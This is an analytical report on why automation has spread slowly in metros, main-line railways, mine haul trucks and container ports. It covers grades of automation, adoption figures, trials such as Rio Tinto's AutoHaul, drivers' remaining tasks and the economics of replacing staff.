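# Why automation stalls in railways, metros, mines and ports, and what that suggests for AI

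## What counts as automated, and how far trains, trucks and ports have got

Automation in railways, mines and ports means giving machines and software the work that a driver or crane operator used to do. It is still limited in all three industries, although they seem well suited to it. Trains follow fixed tracks, mine trucks keep to private roads and port cranes work behind fences, so unexpected events are much rarer than on a city street. Metro trains have run with no staff aboard since 1981, when the Port Liner opened in Kobe, Japan, but at the end of 2023 lines without onboard staff made up only 11% of the world's metro length, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a statistical brief from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP). Autonomous trucks remain a small minority in mining, and fewer than one in ten large container terminals has automated the movement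 of containers. Some people who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence have lately taken this uneven record as a sign that AI will enter physical infrastructure just as slowly.

### What the staff no longer do

"Automated" can mean several things. A train that accelerates and brakes by itself may still have a driver in the cab, and a crane with an empty cabin may have an operator in a nearby office. The clearest way to classify these systems is by which tasks staff no longer perform.

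Railways have a standard scale, the Grade of Automation (GoA), which runs from 0 to 4. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* distinguishes the grades by how four parts of a driver's job are done: setting the train in motion, stopping it, closing the doors and dealing with disruption. At GoA0, which metros don't use, the driver runs on sight with no automatic protection, as on a street tram. On London's Bakerloo line, which is GoA1, the driver does all four jobs, and trackside equipment brakes the train if it passes a red signal. London's Victoria line has run at GoA2 since it opened in 1968. The train controls its own speed and stops itself at the platform, while the driver closes the doors, presses the buttons to start the train and takes over when something fails.

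GoA3 removes the driver but keeps one member of staff aboard. On the Docklands Light Railway in east London, an example from Wikipedia's *List of driverless train systems*, an attendant works the doors and drives the train in an emergency. GoA4, or unattended operation, needs nobody aboard, and the system handles disruption as well as normal running. Line 14 in Paris runs at this grade, though it still has many staff in its control room, stations and workshops. Some operators put staff on GoA4 trains to reassure passengers. UITP's test for this grade is whether the line was designed to run without staff aboard, and the trains usually have no driver's cab.

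A railway can move from GoA1 to GoA3 and still need one employee for every train. People use "driverless" for both GoA3 and GoA4, which is why counts of driverless metros differ. UITP, for example, counts only GoA4.

Mining companies also use the word "autonomous" loosely. The trade article *Top miners back autonomous systems guidelines* describes a six-level scale, from entirely manual to fully autonomous, developed by the Global Mining Guidelines Group, an industry body. It is more useful, though, to distinguish driver assistance, remote control and autonomous haulage. With driver assistance, a person stays in the cab. *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), the NSW Resources Regulator's guideline for mines in New South Wales, separates proximity detection, which only warns of nearby people and vehicles, from collision avoidance, which also acts to make the machine safe, for instance by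 braking. With remote control, the driver leaves the cab but still drives the machine, either within sight of it or from a distant control room ("tele-remote" operation).

In autonomous haulage, trucks drive themselves. Under the international standard ISO 17757, from which the regulator takes its definition, a machine in autonomous mode performs all the safety-critical and earth-moving functions of its job without an operator, though a person may still give it a destination. It works inside an autonomous operating zone, an area the mine sets aside for such machines. The trucks also need maps, a radio network and control software, and the whole package is called an autonomous haulage system. People still enter the zone to inspect and repair machines and to maintain the roads.

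Regulators and statisticians do not always define automation the same way. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015), the state's code of practice, excludes remote-controlled machines unless they also have some autonomous functions, while some industry counts include tele-remote equipment.

Ports add a distinction that mines and metros mostly lack, between automating the handling of information and automating the handling of cargo. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, uses "process automation" for technology that tracks containers, shares data about them or plans their movements. An automated gate, for example, reads a truck's details so that a clerk has only to check them, or has nothing to do. Automated cargo-handling equipment lifts and carries the containers, and includes gantry cranes that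 stack them in the yard and guided vehicles that bring them from the quay. Terminals tend to buy automated gates first because they need little capital and can use existing infrastructure. The ten largest US container ports all have process automation in at least one terminal, but only four have any automated cargo-handling equipment, so whether American ports count as automated depends on which kind is meant.

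"Semi-automated" has two senses in ports. GAO uses it for equipment that needs an operator, in the cabin or at a remote desk, to guide a container through the last few inches. *Automated Container Terminals, 2025*, a page on the website of the standard textbook Port Economics, Management and Policy, uses it for whole terminals. It classes a terminal as semi-automated if container stacking in the yard is automated, fully automated if transport between quay and yard is automated too, and "completely automated" if the ship-to-shore cranes are also automatic or remotely controlled. Remote control of cranes therefore counts towards automation in a port, whereas Western Australia's mining code does not cover trucks driven remotely.

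### The counts

No single organization counts all these machines in the same way. UITP's metro figures stop at the end of 2023. The figures for China, which has opened most of the world's new metro length since 2010, run to June 2026 and come from the national metro association's *2026年上半年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (中国城市轨道交通协会, 2026). The haul truck total comes from GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026), and GlobalData's estimate of the share of mining equipment appears in Robarts's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (2025).

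| Sector and date | What the figure counts | Count | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metros, world, end of 2023 | Lines at GoA4 | 2,279 km in 60 cities | 11% of 20,453 km | UITP |
| Urban rail, China, June 2026 | Lines running at GoA4 | 1,925 km | 14.5% of 13,268 km, which includes trams and light rail | 中国城市轨道交通协会 |
| Surface mines, world, July 2026 | Haul trucks that are autonomous or "autonomous-ready" | 5,684, of which 3,843 in China | 4.2% of key mining equipment in late 2025, a wider group that includes drills, loaders and tele-remote machines | GlobalData; Robarts |
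| Container terminals, world, 2025 | Terminals with automated cargo handling | 76 | 9% of about 850 | Port Economics, Management and Policy |

The metro series is the longest. UITP counted 205 km of GoA4 line in 2000 and 2,279 km in 2023, an average growth of about 11% a year. Total metro length also grew, from 10,922 km in 2013 to 20,453 km in 2023, while the automated share rose from 6% to 11%. By these figures, automated lines made up only about a sixth of the length added in that decade. Old lines with old signals cannot fully explain why most metros still have drivers, because most of the new length opened with drivers too.

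Forecasts of this growth have been both too low and too high. When 53 lines ran unattended, UITP expected 2,200 km by 2025, as reported in International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*, but unattended lines reached that length two years early. At the end of 2018, with 1,026 km in service, UITP expected the length to triple by 2023, but it only a little more than doubled.

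Growth has continued since. Riyadh's driverless network alone added 176 km, according to Hilotin's *List*, a ranking of the longest such systems. In China, the GoA4 length rose from 1,828 km at the end of 2025 (中国城市轨道交通协会, *2025年中国内地城轨交通线路概况*, 2026) to 1,925 km six months later. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by a Paris-based operator, gives a world total of just over 2,300 km, including 1,000 km in China, but these figures look out of date. Replacing its China figure with the Chinese association's end-2025 figure would bring the total to about 3,200 km, though the association includes some kinds of urban rail that UITP may leave out.

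A joint study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger gave a lower figure for 2023 of 1,686 km of GoA4 line, reported in Rolling Stock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* and Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*. Neither article explains why this is almost 600 km below UITP's own count of 2,279 km. The most likely reason is that the study used older data. It gave GoA4 lines 9% of the world's metro length, which implies a network of about 18,700 km. UITP's totals for 2021 were 18,447 km of network and 1,720 km of GoA4 line, so the study's figures look much more like 2021's than 2023's. A narrower definition of a metro could also explain the gap. The gap matters for anyone who reuses the study's forecast of more than 3,400 km by 2030, because the forecast adds 1,751 km of current projects to the lower base, and some of those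 projects may already be included in the 2,279 km.

Automation has spread much faster in mine trucks, though it started slowly. Miners first adopted autonomous equipment in 2008, and Robarts attributes the slow start to high capital costs, poor connectivity, the difficulty of fitting new systems to old ones and uncertain returns, especially at small mines. In May 2023 the world had nearly 1,600 autonomous haul trucks, 975 of them in Australia, S&P Global (2023) reported from GlobalData's figures. China then overtook Australia, growing its fleet from 562 trucks in July 2024 to 2,090 in July 2025 while Australia's grew from 927 to 1,024, according to Mining Technology, a trade publication. Canada had 344 that July and Chile 208, out of a world total of 3,832. Mining Technology expected the total to approach 5,000 by the end of 2030, but it passed 5,000 within a year.

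China accounts for almost all of the latest increase. Subtracting China from GlobalData's totals leaves 1,518 trucks in July 2024, 1,742 in July 2025 and 1,841 in July 2026, so growth elsewhere slowed to about 6% in the latest year. These counts are rough because they include trucks that have the equipment but may still carry drivers. The apparent fall in Australia between 2023 and 2024 probably comes from a recount, since mines there were still adding trucks. The trucks also vary in size. Komatsu has commissioned its 1,000th autonomous truck in the "ultra-class", the largest kind, according to the mining trade journal Skillings, but many of the Chinese trucks are far smaller. China's share of the tonnes that autonomous trucks move must therefore be lower than its two-thirds share of the trucks.

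The port figures are smaller and less certain. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Cumulative Number of Automated Terminals and Automated Surface* and its companion inventory give 77 or 76 automated terminals for 2025, depending on the page, and the compilers warn that their information is probably incomplete. Rodrigue's *Automated Container Terminals, Total Hectares, 2025* maps 49 semi-automated, 16 fully automated and 10 completely automated terminals. In the semi-automated ones, about two-thirds of the total, people still drive the vehicles that run between the quay and the stacks. Automated terminals average 74.7 hectares, against 51.7 for container terminals in general, so they make up 9% of terminals but 14.7% of the land.

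A Chinese vice minister of transport said in June 2026 that the country had 60 automated terminals, 30 of them for containers, according to Xinhua's *China home to eight of world's top 10 ports by cargo throughput* (2026). If the ministry and the textbook use similar definitions, China has about two-fifths of the world's automated container terminals (30 of 76).

### Three meanings of "stall"

People who say that automation has stalled may mean that almost nobody in a sector has adopted it, that adoption rises slowly every year, or that it is common in some places and rare in others. These situations need different kinds of explanation. An obstacle that exists everywhere could explain why a sector has no adoption at all, but not why one country's coal mines buy automated trucks by the hundred while most mines elsewhere have none.

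Metros fit slow adoption, since the automated share of their length has risen slowly over two decades. They don't fit the third meaning, because regions have automated at roughly similar rates, though the Middle East is ahead and North America behind. Asia-Pacific has 67% of the world's automated length but also 63% of all metro length, and Europe has 15% of the automated length and 14% of the total.

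Mines have adopted automated haulage only in some places. Adoption was slow almost everywhere until about 2020, but automated haulage has since become ordinary in parts of China and Australia. Almost 300 mines have some of the autonomous and tele-remote equipment that Robarts describes, and ten of them, seven Chinese and three Australian, hold 30% of it. Container port automation is also concentrated, in large terminals and in certain countries. It has grown steadily since the early 2010s, and Port Economics, Management and Policy leaves open whether it will reach most terminals or remain a niche.

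Driverless operation has spread least on open main-line railways, where trains share track with other traffic and often cross public roads. Regular passenger trains on these lines still have a driver in the cab almost everywhere, even if a computer does some or all of the driving.

Six causes might explain these patterns, alone or together. Drivers and operators do more than steer, start and stop, and their other tasks may still need a person on the spot. The savings in wages may be too small to repay the cost of the equipment. Trains, trucks and cranes last for many years, and owners may wait until they need replacing before automating. Automated machines may work more slowly than skilled people, or cope badly with exceptions (events their designers did not plan for). Workers may have enough bargaining power to prevent or delay automation, and an owner with few competitors may see little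 reason to fight them over it. A company may also fear liability for an accident when nobody is at the controls, or struggle to give the regulator the evidence it requires for safety approval.

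## What a train driver still does: open main lines and closed mine railways

Residual tasks are the parts of a driver's job that remain once a machine can steer, start and stop the vehicle. Tracks steer the train, and some metro trains have controlled their own speed since the 1960s, so the technical case for keeping a driver in a main-line cab rests mostly on the residual tasks. Many of these arise only in unusual situations that don't occur on most trips, so the job looks easier to automate than it is.

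### The rest of the job

Drivers do some of their work while the train stands still. They run tests, enter the train's data into its computer, set the direction of travel and, at the end of a run, park the train and secure its brakes. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, Germany's rail digitalization programme, is developing software to do these jobs. They are repetitive and happen in known places, so they are probably the easiest of the driver's remaining tasks to automate.

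Keeping watch is harder to automate. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) lists what a system would have to perceive to replace a main-line driver, including obstacles, trouble at the doors, emergencies, crimes and impacts. A driver recognizes an impact by sound and feel, but the paper reports finding little research on detecting impacts on main lines. Drivers who know a route also notice problems that nobody told them to look for. The computer scientist Jesse Dunietz wrote in Undark that New York train operators often report an odd sparkle or movement along the line.

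Drivers also have to watch for broken track, though they can do less about it. Track flaws that cause derailments occur most often at the welds between lengths of rail, and a driver can seldom see a cracked weld soon enough to stop. But the driver can feel a rough spot and report it before the next train arrives. Railroads can reduce the need for this by using longer rails, which require fewer welds. Union Pacific, the biggest US freight railroad, began buying 480-foot rails in 2015 in place of 80-foot ones, which will eventually leave about a sixth as many welds, according to a column in Newsday.

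When a long freight train stops unexpectedly, somebody has to find out why, and on a slope somebody has to keep it from rolling away. In November 2018, a connector came apart between two cars of a 2.86 km ore train on the mining company BHP's railway in Western Australia. This triggered the emergency brakes and started a 60-minute countdown, after which the brakes on the affected cars would release. The lone driver got down to apply the handbrakes car by car, but had forgotten to put the main brake handle in its emergency position. When the hour ended, too few handbrakes were on. The train rolled more than 90 km with nobody aboard until BHP's control room deliberately derailed it, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* (2022).

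That train was not automated, and the accident is evidence both for and against automation. Software would not have missed the brake handle step, but applying the handbrakes required a person to walk along the train.

A breakdown with passengers aboard is more urgent. Somebody has to tell them what is happening, stop them from climbing down onto the track and, if necessary, lead them out. Gerard McFadden, engineering director of Govia Thameslink Railway in England, told Undark that it was far better to have a person on the train than to leave 1,300 or 1,700 people waiting for help to arrive.

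### Why better cameras are not enough

A train driver who sees a truck stuck on the track ahead can only sound the horn and apply the emergency brakes. The train cannot swerve, as the Washington Utilities and Transportation Commission notes. The average freight train travelling at 55 mph needs more than a mile (5,280 feet) to stop, according to *Track Safety Basics*, a guide from the American rail safety charity Operation Lifesaver. A fast-moving car needs about 300 feet, according to *Autonomous Trains Are Ready to Roll* (Pressman, 2019).

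If a pickup truck stalls on a crossing 30 seconds before a freight train is due, and the train is moving at 55 mph, or about 81 feet a second, it is 2,420 feet away. That is less than half the mile it needs to stop. With steady braking, it would reach the crossing at 55 × √(1 − 2,420/5,280), or about 40 mph. A computer that braked a full second sooner than a person would gain 81 feet and still hit the truck at about 40 mph. To stop in time, a person or a camera would have to spot the truck from a mile away, more than a minute before the train was due.

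Longer-range sensors would help on straight, level track, but they cannot see round a curve or through a hill. They also have to distinguish distant objects on the track from those beside it, and on a curve a small error in distance can produce the wrong result, as *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* points out.

A sensor at the crossing avoids these difficulties because it is already beside the obstacle and can warn a train that is still miles away. The warning would save the driver of a truck that had been stuck for two minutes, but not the driver of one that stalled 30 seconds before the train arrived. To prevent that second collision, a railway needs barriers, fences or a bridge to keep the truck off the track.

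Keeping people and vehicles off the track is a large job on an open network. The US Department of Transportation has counted 212,000 crossings on 144,000 miles of track, and Operation Lifesaver's *Collisions & Casualties by Year* (2025) lists about 2,250 collisions and more than 260 deaths at crossings in 2024. In Florida, a federally funded project is upgrading 327 crossings and putting up 33 miles of fencing on 195 miles of line that the passenger company Brightline shares with a freight railroad. Mass Transit (2026) reported that trespassing incidents and collisions with vehicles had fallen 30% in a year. However, the project had finished only 173 of the crossings by June 2026, and a single year's figures may partly reflect chance.

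Human drivers cannot prevent every collision, so it could be enough for a system that replaces them to perform as well as they do. To judge that, a railway needs to know how well drivers perform. European rules allow simpler approval of a system whose functions are similar to those of the driver it replaces. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, found too few published measurements of how well drivers detect obstacles, so they made 711 of their own. In controlled experiments they varied the train's speed and the obstacle's size and colour contrast, and recorded each driver's reaction time and distance from the obstacle. Developers can use these figures as a target for obstacle detection, but not for the rest of the job, and Tagiew and Balaji note that no technical system replaces a driver one-to-one.

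### Positive Train Control

American railroads have spent heavily on Positive Train Control (PTC), an automatic braking system meant to prevent four kinds of accident: collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, trains entering work zones, and trains running through a switch in the wrong position. Sensors on the track and switches send information to central servers, which relay conditions ahead to the train, and the system brakes if the engineer fails to. The engineer still drives, so PTC is closer to GoA1 than to an automatic train. It does not detect a truck on a crossing or a person on the line.

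Congress ordered positive train control (PTC) in 2008, after a commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The deadline was the end of 2015, but when it became clear that many railroads would miss it, Congress moved it to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for those that met certain conditions. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, the agency announced on December 29, 2020, two days before the last deadline, that PTC was working on all 57,536 route miles that required it. The agency estimated the cost at about $14 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, while Pressman puts it at $10 billion.

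The work took twelve years partly because the law covered 41 railroads, and each one's locomotives had to respond to the equipment on any other's main line. Some railroad managers doubted that it was the best use of the money. Lance Fritz, then the new chief executive of Union Pacific, said in the 2015 Newsday column that the $2.5 billion his company expected to spend could be used in ways that would save more lives at crossings. The head of the Federal Railroad Administration told Mass Transit that crossing collisions and accidents to pedestrians account for 96% of rail-related deaths in the United States. The accidents that PTC prevents must fall within the other 4%, although that share might be larger without PTC.

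PTC gave the industry a base for automatic driving. Pressman described a plan to run a computer-controlled freight train on 48 miles of test track in Colorado in August 2019, and quoted an analyst who expected extensive automation within five to seven years. Those years have passed, and US freight trains still run with crews, partly because of disputes over crew size.

### European tests with and without a driver

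Europe's railways have concentrated on automating the driving itself, starting from the European Train Control System (ETCS), a common signalling standard. At ETCS Level 2, the railway radios each train a "movement authority", or permission to travel to a certain point. Software can then drive the train to that point while the driver keeps watch, which is GoA2. In a Finnish test on 19 km of main line, a train braked from 100 km/h and stopped within 30 to 80 cm of its target, according to Railway News' *Siemens Mobility Completes GoA2 ETCS Stops with High Accuracy in Finland* (2026). Railways can get this accuracy without replacing drivers, who keep all their other tasks.

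Further automation has to cover the tasks the driver still does. Digitale Schiene Deutschland plans to start with trains that prepare themselves in the yard, so that the driver boards at the first station. Trains would then run automatically between stations, in effect at GoA3, with trained staff still aboard to handle incidents and direct any evacuation.

Most tests without a driver at the controls have taken place on quiet lines, in yards or at test sites. In September 2025 the Czech company AŽD Praha showed experts a passenger train, EDITA, on a 24-km test line, with lidar (laser range-finding) and cameras to watch the track. Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, calls it the first autonomous passenger train in Europe demonstrated in an open environment. In *ARTE*, Bekehermes, Arslan and Naumann describe a German diesel train that could detect signals on a line without the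 European Train Control System (ETCS), and that staff could drive remotely with a tablet. Railway News' *Alstom Launches 5G Remote Train Shunting For Existing Rolling Stock* (2026) reports that Deutsche Bahn and the manufacturer Alstom moved a commuter train around a Munich depot from a distant control centre in January 2026.

Between June and September 2025 the Dutch national operator, NS, tested automatic driving with a converted passenger train, without passengers, on the main line between Hengelo and Enschede and in the yards at both ends, among ordinary traffic. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) reports 49 automatic runs over 392 km, all with a safety driver aboard. After a difficult first week, the train followed its timetable, coupled and uncoupled, and stopped at least 15 m short of buffers and other trains. The team recorded no case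 in which the train missed a real obstacle.

However, the obstacle tests took place in good weather and at 20 km/h. The cameras could reliably detect a person at 50 m and the lidar at 70 m. Assuming the equipment takes one second to react and the train then brakes fully at 1.1 metres per second squared, the team calculated that it could stop within 50 m from 34 km/h but would need 247 m from 80 km/h. The same formula gives about 580 m at the line's limit of 125 km/h, more than eight times the lidar's range. Braakman and colleagues suggest considering a maximum of 30 km/h where the train normally runs faster, and adding trackside sensors at crossings and on curves. The train also lost time at stations because it slowed for people who were standing safely behind the platform line.

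In the trial, NS tested no failures beyond a few safety stops and did not test the train's morning preparation. Staff still had to test the brakes after uncoupling. The trial is good evidence that software can drive a main-line train at low speed, but it left most of the driver's other tasks untested.

Remote operation is the usual solution when an automated train can't handle a situation. In the Dutch trial, a driver in Utrecht could stop the train, take over the controls and continue the journey. Europe's Rail's *Migration scenarios for Remote Driving* (2026) treats remote driving both as a service in its own right and as the fallback for GoA4. A remote driver depends on the train's sensors, though. In a related Dutch test of remotely monitored GoA2 trains, the limits of the installed sensors made it hard for the remote driver to check whether the software had read a signal correctly, according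 to Europe's Rail's *Results of remotely monitored stabling* (2026). Remote driving works well when the software fails but the train still runs. It is much less useful when the train breaks down, because even with a perfect video link, nobody in a control room can apply a handbrake or help a passenger out of a carriage.

In a survey of 519 Europeans described in Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026), respondents strongly accepted GoA2 and GoA3 but were much less willing to accept GoA4. Their worries included safety, reliability and the absence of staff.

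### Rio Tinto's iron-ore railway

The mining company Rio Tinto runs trains with nobody aboard, on a railway that is much easier to automate than a national network. Its AutoHaul system carries iron ore across the Pilbara region of Western Australia, on about 1,700 km of track linking 16 mines to four port terminals. The trains are about 2.4 km long, and an average round trip covers 800 km and takes 40 hours.

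Even there, automation came late and cost more than planned. In February 2012 Rio Tinto announced that it would spend US$518 million, run its first driverless train in 2014 and finish in 2015, according to *Rio Tinto plans world-first driverless rail network* (2012). Briginshaw's *Rio Tinto completes Pilbara automation* reports that the first loaded driverless train ran on July 10, 2018, two months after regulatory approval, and that the company announced completion that December. Rio Tinto gives the final cost as $940 million. If both figures are in US dollars and cover the same work, the project cost about 80% more than planned.

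Fox Business' *Rio Tinto Steams Ahead With First Driverless Ore Train* reports that long testing and software problems delayed the project and led Rio Tinto to lower its target for ore production. Some of the delay came from converting a busy railway. According to Jackson's 2019 interview with Rio Tinto's Shaun Robertson for *Railway Gazette International*, the company fitted new brakes to 224 locomotives and 13,000 wagons in its workshops while the line was running at full capacity. It then laid the new signalling, a version of ETCS Level 2, over the old, and ran automatic trains with drivers aboard during 2017.

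The railway still has 42 public level crossings, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*. Rio Tinto put closed-circuit cameras at all of them, and those with warning lights and barriers also have obstacle detectors. If something blocks a crossing with detectors, the system shortens the approaching train's movement authority so that the train stops before the crossing, and issues a new one when the track is clear. These lineside sensors work for any obstacle that appears before the train is within braking distance.

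Rio Tinto dealt with the driver's other remaining tasks in a similar way. Trackside equipment detects overheated wheels and anything dragging beneath the train, and the train then slows or stops automatically. If an impact detector on the locomotive goes off, a controller in Perth, 1,500 km away, checks the recorded video before letting the train continue.

Jackson reports that drivers still take charge of trains at the ports and coastal yards, guide them through the loading station at two mines and help push them up steep grades from three others. Rapid-response teams of drivers wait at points around the network to inspect and repair stopped trains or drive them away by hand.

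Within a few months of starting, Rio Tinto was running 51 of its 57 sets of trains in the Pilbara unattended. Drivers' times on a section of about 25 minutes had varied by about five minutes either way, while automatic trains varied by only 30 seconds. *Rio Tinto rolls out ‘world’s biggest robot’ in Pilbara* reports that the company also no longer has to take crews almost 1.5 million km a year by road to change shifts mid-journey. Robertson considers the resulting drop in road accidents the largest safety gain.

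In September 2022 part of a driverless train derailed on the line from the Gudai-Darri mine, according to AMSJ's *Mining giant investigates driverless vehicle accident*, and other driverless trains derailed in June 2023 and February 2024. Neighbouring mining companies also reported derailments around that time, so these accidents do not show that automatic trains are more dangerous than trains with drivers.

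The collision of May 13, 2024 is more revealing because it happened while people were dealing with an exception. An ore train had broken in two on a crest, and a crew went out to recover the 222 wagons left behind. A second train then ran into the back of those wagons. According to the Mining and Energy Union's *‘A catastrophic failure of safety systems’* (2024), controllers had mistakenly sent that train an "on-site override", a command meant to let a train with a driver approach a disabled one. The second train was driverless, so nobody on board could notice the mistake. The union says six workers at the far end of the wagons got clear after a mayday call.

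The union is an interested party, and accounts differ. Rio Tinto said nobody was near the collision, and Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024) describes the moving train as a recovery train. The company suspended the override but said its signalling, software and procedures were safe. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau decided not to investigate, while the national rail regulator continued its inquiry, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*. If the union is right, a procedure for trains with drivers failed when staff used it on a driverless train.

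### Closed systems and the metro tunnel

Engineers call a railway closed when fences, tunnels or bridges keep outsiders off the track. Burkhard Stadlmann, an Austrian professor quoted in *Why Don't We Have Driverless Trains Yet?*, says driverless metros of this kind have no obstacle detection and simply "assume a free line". A railway could also be called closed in a broader sense if, like Rio Tinto's, it has one owner, one cargo, few outsiders and compatible equipment.

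Several features of Rio Tinto's railway make its drivers easier to remove. A single owner pays for the crossing sensors and receives the savings. Iron ore can wait for hours beside a desert track without harm. The railway has 42 public crossings, or one for every 40 km of track, compared with roughly one per kilometre in the United States, though the US count is older and may include private crossings. Rio Tinto could also fit every train with the same brakes, whereas NS had to adapt its test train to the Dutch signalling system and write its own trackside software because none existed.

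None of these conditions is enough by itself. Union Pacific owns both its trains and its track, but Fritz said in 2015 that it was not trying to develop driverless trains. Its network has 32,000 route miles, and he wanted to spend on better rail and safer crossings first.

A metro usually has one operator, a uniform fleet and very few outsiders, especially where platform screen doors separate passengers from the track. But it is a harder test of automation than a mine railway because it carries people, and a stalled train may hold hundreds of them in a dark tunnel. More than 2,000 km of metro lines nevertheless run at GoA4, the grade for unattended trains, so the need for evacuation does not rule out unattended operation.

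Metros can run trains with no staff aboard because stations are often only a kilometre or so apart, and staff can reach a stranded train on foot while the control room talks to the passengers. On the Pilbara's mine railways, help may be hours away, but the ore can wait. A main-line passenger train can get stuck far from any station with people who need help quickly, which is why the German plan keeps trained staff aboard even without a driver.

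Distance from help cannot explain why most metros still have drivers, though. Those metros run largely on the same kind of closed track with closely spaced stations, so the reason must be something other than the driver's remaining tasks, such as how much money a railway saves by removing the driver.

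## What removing the driver saves: labour cost and mine trucks

The owner of a vehicle pays upfront to automate it and collects the savings over the vehicle's remaining life. Drivers' pay is the most obvious saving, but it can be too small to cover the cost, and extra output is sometimes worth more.

### The investment test

For one vehicle, the annual saving is:

S = (W × D) − R + G

W is the yearly cost of employing one driver, and D is the number of drivers it takes to cover all the shifts. R is the yearly cost of the remote supervisors and technicians who take over, and G is the yearly value of any extra output. If automating the vehicle costs I, the payback period (the number of years of savings that cover the cost) is:

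Payback = I ÷ S

Payback is easy to work out, but it ignores the savings that come afterwards and treats a dollar saved in five years as equal to a dollar today. Present value corrects for both. It converts the savings over the vehicle's remaining T years into today's money, using a discount rate r that reflects what the owner could earn elsewhere:

PV = S × [1 − (1 + r)^−T] ÷ r

Automation pays if PV is greater than I.

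A mine truck has one seat, but keeping it moving day and night takes several drivers, who also have days off and holidays. *Mine Planning and Selection of Autonomous Trucks* (Price, Cornelius and colleagues, 2020) quotes a manager at the manufacturer Caterpillar who said that a truck with drivers needs 4.5 people and an autonomous one needs less than 0.8. Caterpillar sells these systems, but 4.5 is plausible, because a year has 8,760 hours and a person who works 1,900 of them covers less than a quarter. At Bayan Obo, an iron mine in northern China, each truck has three or four drivers, according to *Unmanned driving system under 5G network conditions at Bayan Obo Iron Mine* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues).

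The table compares a mine truck, a metro train and a freight train with a crew of two, before counting any extra output. It assumes that every employee costs $100,000 a year, which is a round number and not any country's actual wage. It uses Caterpillar's staffing figures for the truck and assumes that 4.5 people also cover each seat on a train. The numbers of staff who remain on the railways and the years of remaining life are guesses.

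| | Mine truck | Metro train | Two-person freight train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who cover the cab | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Staff who remain after automation | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Annual labour saving | $370,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| Remaining life | 8 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| Present value at 8% | $2.1 million | $3.4 million | $7.9 million |

Automating a mine truck looks like an easy decision. In 2018 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that fitting an existing truck for autonomous driving cost about $500,000, according to Roker's *Aussie coal producers dabbling further in automation*. The conversion would pay for itself in about 16 months. Even if each employee cost only $23,500 a year, the labour saving would pay for the equipment on the truck.

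The freight train looks much worse. Rio Tinto's driverless railway cost $940 million and has 57 sets of trains, or about $16.5 million each, twice the present value of the labour saving. Each member of a two-person crew would have to cost about $209,000 a year for the labour saving alone to repay the investment. On a railway that already uses one driver per train, the figure would be about $586,000, because automation would remove only 2.5 jobs per train instead of seven.

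Extra output could easily fill the gap, though. The shortfall of $8.6 million works out at about $765,000 a year. An ore train in the Pilbara typically has 230 wagons (Leung, Hill and Melkumyan, 2023, *Automation and AI Technology in Surface Mining*). If each wagon holds 100 tonnes and the company earns $30 on every additional tonne, little more than one extra trainload a year would be enough. This only works where the railway limits how much the mines can sell, so a freight line that already has spare trains would gain nothing.

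The metro operator in the example could spend up to $3.4 million per train on new signalling, platform doors and everything else that unattended operation requires. If it automated only to GoA3, with an attendant on every train, it would save nothing on labour.

### Cost per tonne and per passenger

The driver's share of the cost of moving each tonne or passenger depends on the size of the load. At $100,000 per driver, the drivers of a truck that carries 290 tonnes, makes two trips an hour and works 5,500 hours a year cost about 14 cents a tonne. The drivers of a 60-tonne truck on the same schedule cost 68 cents. Mines with expensive drivers therefore have a strong reason to buy very large trucks, and once they do, the driver is a small part of the cost of moving rock.

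A mine that pays its drivers $20,000 a year can use 60-tonne trucks and still spend only 14 cents a tonne on driving. Low wages reduce the driving cost per tonne and small trucks raise it by roughly as much, so a Chinese mine can spend about as much per tonne on drivers as an Australian one. But removing the driver saves much less per truck, so the automation has to be correspondingly cheap.

A metro driver costs 23 cents per passenger on a train that carries two million people a year, but 90 cents on one that carries half a million. Removing the driver saves the same amount per train, but makes more difference to the finances of the quiet line. Automation would also let that line run short trains more often without paying for more crews.

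A two-person crew costs about 20 cents per tonne on an ore train that makes 200 round trips a year of 800 km each. The train carries its load hundreds of kilometres further than a mine truck does, so labour is a very small part of the cost of moving a tonne one kilometre. Freight railways already run long trains, which makes their crews highly productive and leaves less to save by removing the crew.

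### Costs that a whole mine shares

Wood Mackenzie found no real difference in net present value (the present value of the savings minus the investment) between automated and conventional iron-ore mines, because high capital spending offset the lower running costs. This conflicts with the simple test, which implies that every mine with well-paid drivers should have automated by 2018.

Besides the equipment on each truck, the mine has to pay for a radio network that covers every working area, a control room, software licences and training. In the example, the labour saving leaves about $1.6 million per truck for these shared costs. A fleet of 15 trucks could cover about $24 million of shared costs, and a fleet of 70 could cover about $114 million.

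This is probably why large mines automated first. The earliest adopters had more than 70 trucks, according to Caterpillar's *Milestone* (2022), which also claims that automation now pays for fleets of fewer than 15. Caterpillar has an interest in persuading small mines of this, but the shared costs should fall as suppliers reuse software from one mine to the next.

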